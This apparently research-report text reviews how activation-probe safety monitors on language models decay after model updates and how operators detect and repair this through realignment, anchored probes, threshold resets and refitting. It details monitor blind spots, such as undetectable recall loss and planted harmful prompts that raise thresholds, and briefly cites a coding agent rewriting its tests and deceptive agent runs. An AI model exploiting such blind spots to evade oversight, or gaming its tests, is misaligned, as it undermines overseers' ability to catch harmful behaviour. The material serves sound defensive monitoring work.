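A monitor that checks 10,000 conversations a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, raises about 58 alarms a day if it has 80% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. If an update halves its recall, it raises about 54. The daily count varies by seven or eight by chance, so the operator would need nearly two months of alarms from each side of the update to detect the difference reliably, assuming constant traffic. A large rise in false alarms, by contrast, would be visible on the first day.

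The distribution of unlabelled scores contains more information than the alarm rate, but neither can show on its own why more conversations have started to score highly. Users may be asking for worse things, or the probe may be misreading harmless conversations. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that without some assumption about how the data have changed, no method can estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data in every case.

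Their own method, average thresholded confidence, picks a confidence level on labelled data so that the share of examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy. It then estimates accuracy on new, unlabelled data as the share of examples above that level. If an update made a probe more confident but no more accurate, the estimate would be too high. Later work has not removed the limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that guarantees for each class separately also need an extra assumption. This matters for monitors because recall is measured on a single class.

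Stored harmless prompts avoid the difficulty for false positives, because the operator already knows their labels. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer, counting a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved. The direct count simply counts how many stored harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. The estimated rate assumes that harmless scores follow a bell curve, with average μ₀ and spread σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. For a threshold T, it calculates

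ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

and warns if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC (Duan's criteria) | 2% | 100% |
| Direct count | 94% | 89% |
| Estimated rate | 92% | 90% |
| Any change in score distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 97% | 54% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 48% | over 90% |

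The test for any change in the distribution gives a false warning in almost half of the undamaged cases, because most updates shift scores a little. Average thresholded confidence ranked the cases slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), so its low score is due to where its warning level was set.

Estimating the false-positive rate requires both the average and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Suppose 1% of harmless scores exceed the threshold. Raising the average by half a standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to 3.4%, increasing the standard deviation by a fifth raises it to 2.6%, and the two changes together raise it to 6.4%. Among the combinations where the false-positive rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5, the shift in the average alone accounted for the size of the change in only 27%, compared with 86% for the average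 and standard deviation together.

None of the checks on harmless prompts can detect that recall has fallen if an update lowers the scores of harmful prompts but leaves the scores of harmless ones unchanged.

Some operators may prefer to compare activations directly, without using the probe, for instance by measuring how far the average activation has moved. Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments on Mistral-7B show that this can be badly misleading. Training for 25 steps on general instructions moved the average harmless activation by 28.9 units, almost entirely at right angles to the probe's direction. Training for 100 steps on safety data moved it by only 22.3 units, with about 0.8 units along the probe's direction. Yet across layers, the false-positive rate was typically off target by a factor of 4.6 after the safety training, compared with 1.6 after the general-instruction training. In each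 of their three datasets, the false-positive rate was furthest off target after 25 steps, rather than 100 or 400, though each result comes from one training run.

General measures of similarity between two models' activations have a mixed record. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that three such measures each correlated with loss of accuracy at above 0.92. One of the three, centred kernel alignment, equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. In Shire and Kim's test of the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled. The findings may be compatible, since a small shift can push many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold with little effect on accuracy elsewhere.

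The angle between the old and new directions for a property is no better as a warning, since it did not predict the change in AUROC in Tsatsos's study. No probe in that study lost much AUROC, so some larger angle could still be a bad sign. The angle also depends on how the operator scales the activations. For one model family, the unscaled angle varied from about 8 to 51 degrees depending on the prompts, because a few very large activation values dominated it. After scaling, it stayed close to 35 degrees.

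### Predicting which monitors to test first

Duan's predictor is meant to rank monitors by how much AUROC they are expected to lose, before anyone has run the updated model. Its inputs include the type of update, the monitor, the layer, and the probe's original AUROC and recall. They also include measures of the probe's geometry, such as the length of its weight vector and the distance between the average activations of the two classes. Standard machine-learning methods, mostly ensembles of decision trees, estimate the change in AUROC from these inputs.

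Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables, which return the average past loss for, for example, the same monitor and type of update. The scores below are rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order matches the real one and 0 means no relation. In each row, the predictor ranked cases from a group missing from its training data.

| Group left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
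|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the threshold for success, and the predictor fell short of it on an unseen model. This failure matters because an operator whose model is not one of Duan's two would be relying on this kind of prediction.

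The largest gain may also be overstated. Duan counts separate and merged LoRAs as two families, although they damaged probes almost identically. When one was left out, the other stayed in the training data, and the predictor could connect the two through other inputs, such as the subject of the fine-tuning. The lookup table couldn't do this because it was organised by family. Each score is also the best of several versions, and the predictor had more versions than the lookup table.

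When only 30% of the combinations of monitor and layer could be re-tested, the predictor's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than a lookup table or random choice did. Duan recommends using the predictor only to decide the order of tests, not to replace them.

A later result supports that caution, because it shows decay in a monitor that an operator would have tested last if they had ordered the tests by Duan's averages. Bakker and Louizos, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of ordinary frozen probes for XSTest, the prompt set behind Duan's most stable monitor, fell by roughly 8 to 10 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell by 8.1 points after one LoRA was trained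 on 256 examples.

### What developers have published

It is unclear from public evidence whether developers re-test their probes at every release. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on designing and evaluating probes rather than on how a company maintains them. Shire and Kim assume that a model is replaced while its probe and threshold stay the same, and they make no claim about any deployed system. Their results therefore show the harm that skipping the re-test could do, but are not evidence that any developer skips it. The closest published routine they cite comes from computer security, where Berlin (2026) recalibrates a detector's scores on harmless examples each time a new version of the detector is released.

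## Repairing a monitor without new labels

If an update has moved a signal without removing it, an operator can restore a frozen probe without new labels. Realignment does this after the update by mapping the new model's activations back towards the old model's. Alternatively, the operator can plan ahead by building the probe from the start on features that change little between models.

Both methods are most useful when the operator no longer has the original training examples, for instance because they contained private data that had to be deleted. An operator who still has the examples can refit a prompt monitor on them, which also needs no new labels.

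### Mapping new activations back to old ones

Realignment starts with a set of unlabelled prompts. The operator runs each prompt through both versions of the model and saves the activation at the same layer and token position. This gives a pair for each prompt, xᵢ from the new model and yᵢ from the old one. The operator then looks for a matrix A and a vector c that bring every A·xᵢ + c close to yᵢ. Regularised least squares finds them by minimising

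Σᵢ |A·xᵢ + c − yᵢ|² + λ|A|²

The sum measures how far the mapped activations are from the old ones. The penalty, λ times the sum of the squares of A's entries, keeps the entries small. Without it, a map fitted on too few prompts could reproduce every pair exactly and still be wrong on other prompts. This is a risk because A has 16.8 million entries when each activation has 4,096 numbers.

The problem has an exact solution. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average new and old activations. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = ȳ − A·x̄. Doing the same for A gives

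A = S_yx (S_xx + λI)⁻¹

where S_yx = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ, S_xx = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose activations were single numbers, and three prompts gave 1, 2 and 3 on the old model and 3, 5 and 7 on the new one. Then S_xx is 8 and S_yx is 4. With λ = 0, A is 0.5 and c is −0.5, which recovers the old values exactly. With λ = 2, A is 0.4 and c is 0, and the mapped values are 1.2, 2 and 2.8. The penalty pulls the mapped values towards their average, so a monitor with a threshold of 2.9 would now miss the third prompt, even though the prompts are still ranked in the same order.

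The last step is to apply the frozen probe to the mapped activation:

w·(A·x + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe with new weights Aᵀw and a new constant. The operator can compute both once, and the repaired monitor then takes no more compute to run than the old one.

For a linear probe, the formula for A implies that Aᵀw is exactly the probe the operator would get by skipping the map and using regularised least squares to train a new probe to predict the old probe's scores. Realignment therefore copies the old probe's scores, including its errors. The operator can check the repair without labels by setting aside some of the prompts and measuring how well the realigned scores match the old ones. This check is better than measuring how well the map reproduces whole activations, because a map can fit most of an activation closely and still fit poorly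 along w.

Published studies use slightly different maps. Duan writes the map as A, without the constant c, and fits one for each model, update and layer, but does not say how. Dingeto uses both A and c, which makes the map affine. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) also uses affine maps, and trains one in each direction between two models, with a penalty that encourages each map to undo the other.

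If an update adds the same vector to every activation, A cannot in general remove it without the constant. The monitor's scores may then stay too high or too low, and AUROC would not show this.

### Duan's repair test

Duan tested repairs on 216 combinations, or cells, 54 for each of the four monitors, after three updates. The possible repairs, from cheapest to most expensive, were:

- leaving the probe alone
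- realignment
- recalibrating the scores
- training a small classifier on a few labels
- retraining the probe fully

Each cell was matched with the option that worked with the least effort. In 105 cells the probe had not decayed enough to need a repair, and in the other 111 realignment was sufficient.

| Monitor | Cells repaired | AUROC change before repair | Original AUROC | AUROC after realignment |
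|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 51 of 54 | −0.13 to −0.15 | 0.855 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
| Harmful requests | 27 of 54 | −0.017 after privacy training, more after safety training | 0.951 | 0.954 to 0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 of 54 | −0.013 to −0.045 | not reported | not reported |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 9 of 54 | −0.001 to −0.010 | not reported | not reported |

Duan fitted the maps on prompts that were not in the test sets and ran two controls. One shuffled the pairs, so the map learned to turn the new model's activation for one prompt into the old model's activation for another. The other replaced the map with a random rotation. Both made the probes much worse than using them with no map, so the improvement depends on matching the same prompt across the two models.

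A cell counted as repaired if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70, which is a weak standard. A monitor that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 and recovered to 0.85 would qualify, although by the earlier formula it would still lack 37% of its original separation. The personal-data and harmful-request monitors did far better than the standard required. Duan reports only that the other two monitors, which account for 33 of the 111 repairs, met it.

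The 111 successes are not independent either. All monitors on a layer share one map, so two models, three updates and six layers could produce at most 36 maps. An operator can therefore repair every monitor on a layer with one fit, but the perfect record is weaker evidence than 111 independent successes would be.

Because realignment was always enough, the test also doesn't show whether the more demanding repairs would have worked better. In a separate test on a different set of cells, Duan found that refitted probes had a median recovery of 98%, close to the 92% to 102% that realignment achieved for personal data. Duan measured the repairs only by AUROC, which doesn't show how many false alarms the repaired monitors would have raised at their old thresholds.

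### Larger changes to the model

Dingeto's results suggest that realignment can undo much larger changes. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored the probes in all nine cases. In three cases, the probe had gone stale as its model kept training. In the other six, the probe was moved between models trained from different random starting points, and the frozen probe had performed at chance.

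The map has to be very flexible to do this. A pure rotation was not enough, and corrections limited to one or four directions recovered almost nothing. An operator who simplifies the map to avoid overfitting may therefore lose much of the repair.

A less constrained map needs more data to fit. Dingeto's synthetic models have 256 numbers per activation, so if the maps came from those models, 7,000 pairs is about 27 per dimension. At the same ratio, a model with 4,096 numbers per activation would need about 112,000 pairs. These could come from fewer prompts, because a monitor that reads every token can take many pairs from one text, although neighbouring tokens share some of their information. A short fine-tuning run probably changes a model less than training from a new random start does, so it may need fewer pairs.

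Chen and colleagues extended the method to models of different sizes. They trained probes for eight text-classification tasks on Pythia-70M, then mapped the activations of the larger Pythia-160M into the smaller model's space. Without retraining, the probes were about as accurate on average as probes trained directly on the larger model. Because the two models have different numbers of layers, the researchers first chose the pair of layers whose activations correlated best.

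A map that works well on average can still transfer some directions badly. Chen and colleagues took directions that change a model's output language and transferred them between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The method worked well for some languages and poorly for others. They tested steering rather than detection, but a probe also depends on a single direction, so the operator should check each repaired probe separately.

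### What realignment requires

The operator must be able to run the old model or have saved its activations before the update. At two bytes per number, 10,000 activations of 4,096 numbers take only about 82 megabytes per layer. If the only aim is to repair one known linear probe, the probe's scores on the old model's activations are enough.

The prompts need no labels, but their content matters. Fitting the map only on recipe requests provides little information about how the update changed activations on requests for weapons. A sample of ordinary traffic may contain very few such requests, so the operator should add unlabelled prompts on the subjects the monitor covers.

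A large change in activations does not by itself justify realignment. In Tsatsos's study, activations after distillation had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's for the same prompt, yet the frozen probes kept their AUROC. Realignment would have added fitting error for little gain. It might also have undone an improvement, because the new models often separated the classes better than the base models did, and realignment is meant to reproduce the old separation.

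### Describing inputs by their distance to anchors

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, try to avoid the need for a fitted map. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each new input by how far its activation is from the activation of each anchor. The distance between activations u and v is the angle between them, in radians:

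s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

With k anchors a₁, …, aₖ, the description of an input x is a list of k angles, where h(x) is the model's activation on x:

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ))]

An ordinary linear probe then takes these angles as its input. The main version joins the activations of all layers into one vector before computing the angles, which avoids having to match layers between models. The number of angles doesn't depend on a model's width or depth. Most experiments use 300 or 600 anchors.

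Suppose an input has the activation (3, 4), and two anchor inputs have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the input's activation and the anchors' are 0.93 and 0.64 radians (53° and 37°). If a new model rotated every activation by 90 degrees, the input would move to (−4, 3) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles would stay the same. A probe on the angles would return the same score, while a probe on the raw activations might fail completely. The operator has to run the anchors through the new model to compute the new angles. This method protects only against rotation and uniform scaling, because stretching the activations unevenly, skewing them or shifting them changes the angles. Dingeto found that rotation explained only about half of the drift.

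### Moving anchored probes between models

Bakker and Louizos trained anchored probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others. For most tasks, they used six open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and for mathematics they used four models.

On the question-answering sets (TruthfulQA, MMLU and SciQ), the probe predicts which of two answers is correct, just before the model answers. On BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, it predicts whether the safety classifier Llama Guard will flag the model's reply as unsafe. On the mathematics set MATH-500, it reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The last column of the table uses the source model whose probe transferred best to the other models with labelled data.

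| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, average source | Anchored probe, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

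Anchoring reduces a probe's accuracy only slightly, and on some tasks anchored probes transfer almost perfectly. Ordinary probes could be tested only between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and they didn't transfer at all. Across the question-answering tests, ordinary probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480 on the new model, compared with 0.940 for anchored probes.

According to the paper's summary, transferred probes keep at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of same-model probes, calculated as (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (same-model AUROC − 0.5). That holds for averages over groups of tasks, not for every task. The selected probes keep 81% on BeaverTails and only 59% on TruthfulQA.

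Most of the TruthfulQA loss comes from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on which probes from the other five models averaged 0.464, slightly worse than chance. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of the questions correctly, yet a probe trained on it did well. Across the models, probes transferred worse to those that answered fewer questions correctly. A probe trained on Llama's 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but a probe trained on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.505 on the smaller one.

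The losses matter most in safety monitoring, and AUROC understates them. Most operators would need a false-positive rate much lower than 10%, but even at 10%, recall on BeaverTails was 82% for a same-model anchored probe, 55% for the average transferred probe and 64% for the selected transferred probe. On Toxic-chat, recall was 66%, 48% and 53%, respectively.

Results on models from other families were mixed. Toxic-chat probes transferred to OLMo-3-7B scored 0.876, close to the 0.896 of probes trained on that model, but those transferred to Gemma-3-12B scored 0.726, compared with 0.869 for probes trained on it. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.524, while one trained on that model scored 0.787, so the signal was present but the transferred probe did not detect it. On all three models, transferred probes scored lower on BeaverTails than on Toxic-chat, with a low of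 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B. However, only 1% to 5% of the BeaverTails replies were unsafe, too few for a reliable estimate.

A developer can't tell in advance which transfers will fail. Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes transfer better between models whose anchors are arranged similarly, and found only a weak correlation (0.15 with AUROC). A developer who moves an anchored probe to a new model therefore needs labelled examples to find out whether it works, even though the move requires none.

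### Anchored probes after a model update

Moving between unrelated models is a harder test than most updates. Bakker and Louizos also followed Duan's design for updates to a single model. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained probes on 315 XSTest prompts, which also served as the anchors, and tested the probes on the other 135. The updates were 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, and LoRA or QLoRA training on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests.

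The table shows the change in AUROC. Where a cell has two figures, they are for 256 and 512 training examples. The single-layer columns average over six layers, and the last column is for one anchored probe on those six layers joined together.

| Model and update | Ordinary, single layer | Anchored, single layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 4-bit | −0.036 | −0.026 | −0.003 |
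| 3B, 8-bit | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| 3B, LoRA | −0.097, −0.080 | −0.068, −0.040 | −0.033, −0.036 |
| 3B, QLoRA | −0.093, −0.098 | −0.074, −0.071 | −0.042, −0.033 |
| 7B, 4-bit | −0.002 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
| 7B, 8-bit | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| 7B, LoRA | −0.081, −0.051 | −0.130, −0.065 | −0.003, −0.004 |
| 7B, QLoRA | −0.048, −0.058 | −0.067, −0.075 | −0.001, −0.012 |

The joined probe lost less performance than the ordinary probes after every update, and almost none on the 7-billion-parameter model. But anchoring may not be the reason, because on that model anchored probes on single layers lost more than ordinary ones after every round of fine-tuning. Much of the benefit could come from joining the layers, since a change in one layer then affects only part of the probe's input. The researchers did not test an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers after the updates, so their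 results can't separate the two effects.

On the smaller model, the joined probe's advantage over single-layer anchored probes also comes largely from its higher starting AUROC, which was 0.993 compared with 0.938. If we convert AUROC to separation with the earlier formula, the joined probe lost about 29% of its separation after LoRA training on 256 examples, and the single-layer probes lost about 27%. On the larger model, the joined probe still has an advantage by this measure, since it lost about 6% and the single-layer probes lost about 48%.

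In these tests, unlike those between models, Bakker and Louizos compared the updated model's activations with the old model's saved activations for the anchors, which removes the protection against rotation. When they ran the anchors through the updated model instead, the single-layer probes on the 7-billion-parameter model lost only about half as much after fine-tuning. The joined probes did not improve consistently, and on the smaller model with 512 examples their losses grew from about 0.035 to about 0.06. An operator who uses joined probes should therefore save the anchors' old activations before an update.

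Nobody has compared realignment with anchored probes on the same updates. Realignment has the practical advantage of working on probes already in use. Duan tested it on four kinds of monitor, while the update test for anchored probes covered only XSTest. Anchored probes suit a developer who expects to replace the base model and can't keep the old one.

### When neither method can work

Neither method can recover information the model no longer holds, as in Dingeto's experiment, where freshly fitted probes also failed. If a realigned probe performs poorly, the operator should therefore fit a reference probe before collecting more prompts to improve the map.

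Both methods also preserve what the old probe was trained to detect. If the updated model misbehaves in a new way, like the coding agent that began rewriting its tests, even a perfect realignment only reproduces the score the old probe would have given that behaviour in the old model. That score may be low, so a repaired monitor still needs to be tested on fresh, labelled responses.

A successful repair can also leave the threshold wrong, as in the example where the penalty pulled the mapped values towards their average. Even without a penalty, least squares gives predictions that vary less than the values they predict. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the old threshold flagged 1% of them. If the realigned scores reproduce 81% of the variance of the old ones, their standard deviation is 0.9 times the old one, and the same threshold flags only about 0.5%. Recall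 would probably fall too, because the scores of harmful prompts also move towards the average. After any repair, the operator should run stored harmless prompts through the new model, score them with the repaired probe and set the threshold again.

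## Retraining a monitor and what it costs

When realignment fails or isn't possible, the operator has to refit the probe. Fitting takes the fewest resources, and most go to obtaining examples and testing the result. These steps have to be repeated at different times.

| Cost | When it recurs | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled training examples | When the target changes or the old examples no longer suit it | Up to 1,000 per monitor (Duan); about 70,000 synthetic prompts (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) |
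| Fresh on-policy examples | After updates, for monitors of the model's own behaviour | 424 deceptive runs out of 4,080 in AgentDecept |
| Recording activations | Every model version | One pass of the model over every example |
| Fitting | Every refit | 1,000 training steps on a small machine (Kramár and colleagues) |
| Resetting the threshold | Every model version | One pass over 1,000 harmless prompts (Shire and Kim) |
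| Validation | Every refit | 13,857 validation and 54,439 test examples (Kramár and colleagues) |

### Fitting against everything else

Suppose an operator refits a linear probe on 1,000 examples, with each example's activations averaged into one vector of 4,096 numbers. Each training step takes about 8 million arithmetic operations to compute the scores and another 8 million to compute the weight updates. A thousand steps take about 16 billion operations, which is what a model with 8 billion parameters uses to process one token. If the examples average 500 tokens, recording their activations means running that model on 500,000 tokens, which takes about 500,000 times as much computation as fitting the probe.

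Kramár and colleagues used only 3,175 training examples, but about 22 times as many validation and test examples. That ratio overstates the human work, because 17,108 of the test examples were made by automatically applying known jailbreaks to existing attack prompts, and 33,132 were short harmless prompts, many of them from ordinary traffic. Still, an operator who budgets only for training data will leave out most of the examples.

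A refit may need very few labels. Sadhu and colleagues built a probe for rule violations from ten labelled pairs by subtracting the average activation on compliant cases from the average on violations. Rebuilding it the same way on nine models and several fine-tuned versions gave AUROCs within 0.007 of the original. But the full procedure uses more labelled examples to choose the layer and threshold. The task was also fairly easy, since word counts alone reached 0.896, compared with 0.952 for the probe.

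Resetting the threshold takes one pass over stored harmless prompts. In nine tests where the frozen threshold had mostly raised too many alarms, Shire and Kim found that resetting it brought the average false-positive rate to within a relative 2% of its target. A reset does not restore the original recall. The Mistral update that raised false alarms fifteenfold also raised recall from 40% to 79%, and the reset then lowered recall to 35%.

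The stored prompts must not include harmful ones. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is at about the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts are enough to raise it above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim planted ten such prompts, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

### Storing activations

At a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, each token takes up 8,192 bytes per layer.

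| Stored activations | Size |
|---|---|
| One example averaged over its tokens, one layer | 8 KB |
| 3,175 averaged examples, one layer | 26 MB |
| Every token of a million-token input, one layer | 8.2 GB |
| The same input, 46 layers | 377 GB |
| 812 inputs of 900,000 tokens, one layer | 6.0 TB |

The last row uses the number of long harmless prompts in the Gemini test set, though Gemini's actual width is not public. Storage is negligible for short prompts and a probe that averages activations. An operator needs to store activations for each token only if the probe combines scores in some other way, or if the operator wants to try several pooling rules.

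Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk because it makes trying new probe designs much faster. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probes read every layer, recommend generating activations during training instead of saving them. Both recommendations make sense given the table, since saving activations from every layer multiplies the storage needed by the number of layers.

An operator can use saved activations to refit a monitor only until the next model update, and then has to record them again. The texts and labels stay useful much longer, so they are the most important to keep, but the old activations are still worth saving for realignment.

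### An illustrative year of maintenance

Suppose an operator runs six monitors, two of which are meant to detect misbehaviour by agents. It serves a base model and 40 LoRA adapters trained for particular customers, and updates the base model four times a year. It has to retrain all the adapters after each update, so it releases 4 × 41 = 164 model versions a year and has 164 × 6 = 984 combinations of monitor and version to maintain.

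These numbers are invented. Assume also that a re-test uses 1,200 stored examples and a refit uses 700. For fresh data, assume that each agent monitor needs 100 new positives and that the model misbehaves in 10% of sessions. A judge model screens the sessions, and then a person confirms each positive.

| Job | Examples to run in a year | Examples for people to check |
|---|---|---|
| Re-test every combination | 1,180,800 | 0 |
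| Refit every combination on old data | 688,800 | 0 |
| Collect new positives for every version | 328,000 new agent sessions | 32,800 |
| Collect new positives for base versions only | 8,000 new agent sessions | 800 |

Checking 32,800 positive sessions at ten minutes each takes about 5,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three people. Restricting collection to the four base versions reduces this to about 130 hours, but the operator then has to accept that an adapter could introduce a new kind of misbehaviour that the stored examples don't cover.

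Re-tests and refits on old data need no human labelling, so the operator can automate them, and will probably have to. If 43% of the 960 combinations involving adapters had a big drop in AUROC, as in Duan's LoRA results, about 410 monitors a year would need repair.

### Does refitting restore accuracy?

Refitting matters most when a developer has trained the model to lower the probe's score. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, using Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not been trained to avoid toxic replies. They fitted each probe to 500 of the model's replies to toxic comments, which a separate text classifier had labeled, and used 50 more to set the probe's threshold.

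They then trained the model in two ways. The first was preference training (direct preference optimization), which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. Either a probe or the text classifier chose the less toxic reply as the one to favour. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, with the probe's estimated probability of toxicity added as a penalty. The table shows AUROCs after training. "Held-out" probes are old probes that were not used to train the model.

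| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | – | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

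Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitted probes consistently recover high accuracy. This was true in five of the six runs, but most of the old probes had not lost much to begin with. Refitting helped most clearly in the run that used one probe as a penalty, where AUROC was 0.942 for the old probe and 0.973 for the refitted ones. After all three rounds of preference training, the refitted probes did slightly or clearly worse than the held-out ones.

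The score of 0.770 may be partly due to a shortage of positive examples. A model that gives toxic replies 11% of the time produces only about 55 in 500, about half as many as before training. The score may also be noise. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 test prompts. If they computed the AUROCs on the same prompts, this one is based on about 11 toxic replies and has a margin of error of roughly 0.17. They ran each condition once and warn that their results are noisy. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, so the study is weak evidence about deception.

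*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is better evidence, because the frozen probe did fail and new probes still worked. The study also compared updating a probe continuously during training with replacing it with a newly fitted one after each update. It concludes that refitting the probe at all matters more than which of these methods is used.

In both cases the probe's weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees, but that angle is a poor measure of how much the model changed. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes using different samples of comments, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees, even though the model was the same.

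### One refit can be unlucky

Some probes also vary when retrained on identical data, because training starts from random weights. Kramár and colleagues tried 100 random starting points, or seeds, for each design. To show how much the results vary, the table compares the weighted test error of a typical seed (the one with the median validation error), the seed they kept for its low validation error, and the seed that did best on the test set.

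| Probe | Typical seed | Seed kept | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window (selected) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, exponential average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Across the designs that Kramár and colleagues compared this way, choosing among 100 seeds lowered the error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but the median reduction was only 0.3 points. Switching from the averaging linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. Trying many seeds is therefore worthwhile mainly for unstable designs such as the maximum probe. For one linear probe, choosing the seed by validation error slightly raised the test error. The gap between the last two columns suggests that better validation data would often help more than additional seeds.

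Extra seeds add little cost for short inputs because they can reuse the same recorded activations, but training on long inputs cost the Gemini team 22 times as much. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights doesn't need extra seeds, because it has a single best solution for a given set of examples. Refitting on several random subsets of the examples, as Duan did, is a better check in that case.

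### When a text-based monitor is cheaper

A text-based monitor doesn't read the monitored model's activations, so it doesn't have to be refitted when that model is updated. One such monitor can serve all 41 versions in the example above, though it still needs testing on each new version's responses.

The drawback of a separate classifier is that it uses more computation per message than a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give illustrative figures of 0.1% of the main model's computation for a probe and 0.6% to 25% for separate classifiers of different sizes.

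Let S be the cost of serving one model version until its next update, r the text monitor's share of that cost, and F the cost of maintaining the probe for that version. The probe is cheaper if

S × (r − 0.001) > F

If maintaining a probe costs $500 per model version, the probe is cheaper than a classifier that adds 25% to serving costs once serving that version costs more than about $2,000. For a classifier that adds 2%, the threshold is about $26,000. A probe may therefore be worth maintaining for a heavily used base model but not for a customer adapter with little traffic.

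Duan considers text monitors easier to reuse across models because they are independent of the model they monitor. Sadhu and colleagues consider this independence a drawback, because a text monitor stays fixed when the monitored model is fine-tuned. They also note that training a text monitor takes between 1,000 and 100,000 labelled pairs, whereas a probe can be rebuilt from ten. For an operator with many adapters, Duan's point seems more important, because a text monitor that already works needs no new training set.

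Frequent changes to the rules also favour a text-based monitor, provided it can reason. Sadhu and colleagues wrote sets of four cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone revealed whether there was a violation. A language model that reasoned step by step got all four right in 74% of the 40 sets it tried. The best refitted probe did so in 11%, and guessing would in 6%. The language model did no better than chance when it had to answer in one token, so its advantage requires more compute per message.

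A two-stage system, in which a probe decides which messages the text monitor reads, costs less than running the text monitor on every message. But the probe has to be maintained, because if its accuracy decays and it passes an attack as harmless, the text monitor never receives that attack.

### What to try first

The order below starts with the steps that need the least new data.

| Step | What it needs | Reason to go further |
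|---|---|---|
| 1. Re-test, and reset the threshold if false alarms have moved | Stored labelled examples | Recall is too low at the target false-positive rate |
| 2. Realign | Unlabelled prompts and the old model or its saved activations | Realigned scores don't match the old ones on prompts left out of the fit, or recall is still too low |
| 3. Refit on old data | The original training examples | The new probe fails on the old test set or on fresh responses |
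| 4. Collect new data | Fresh labelled examples | A probe fitted to them still fails |

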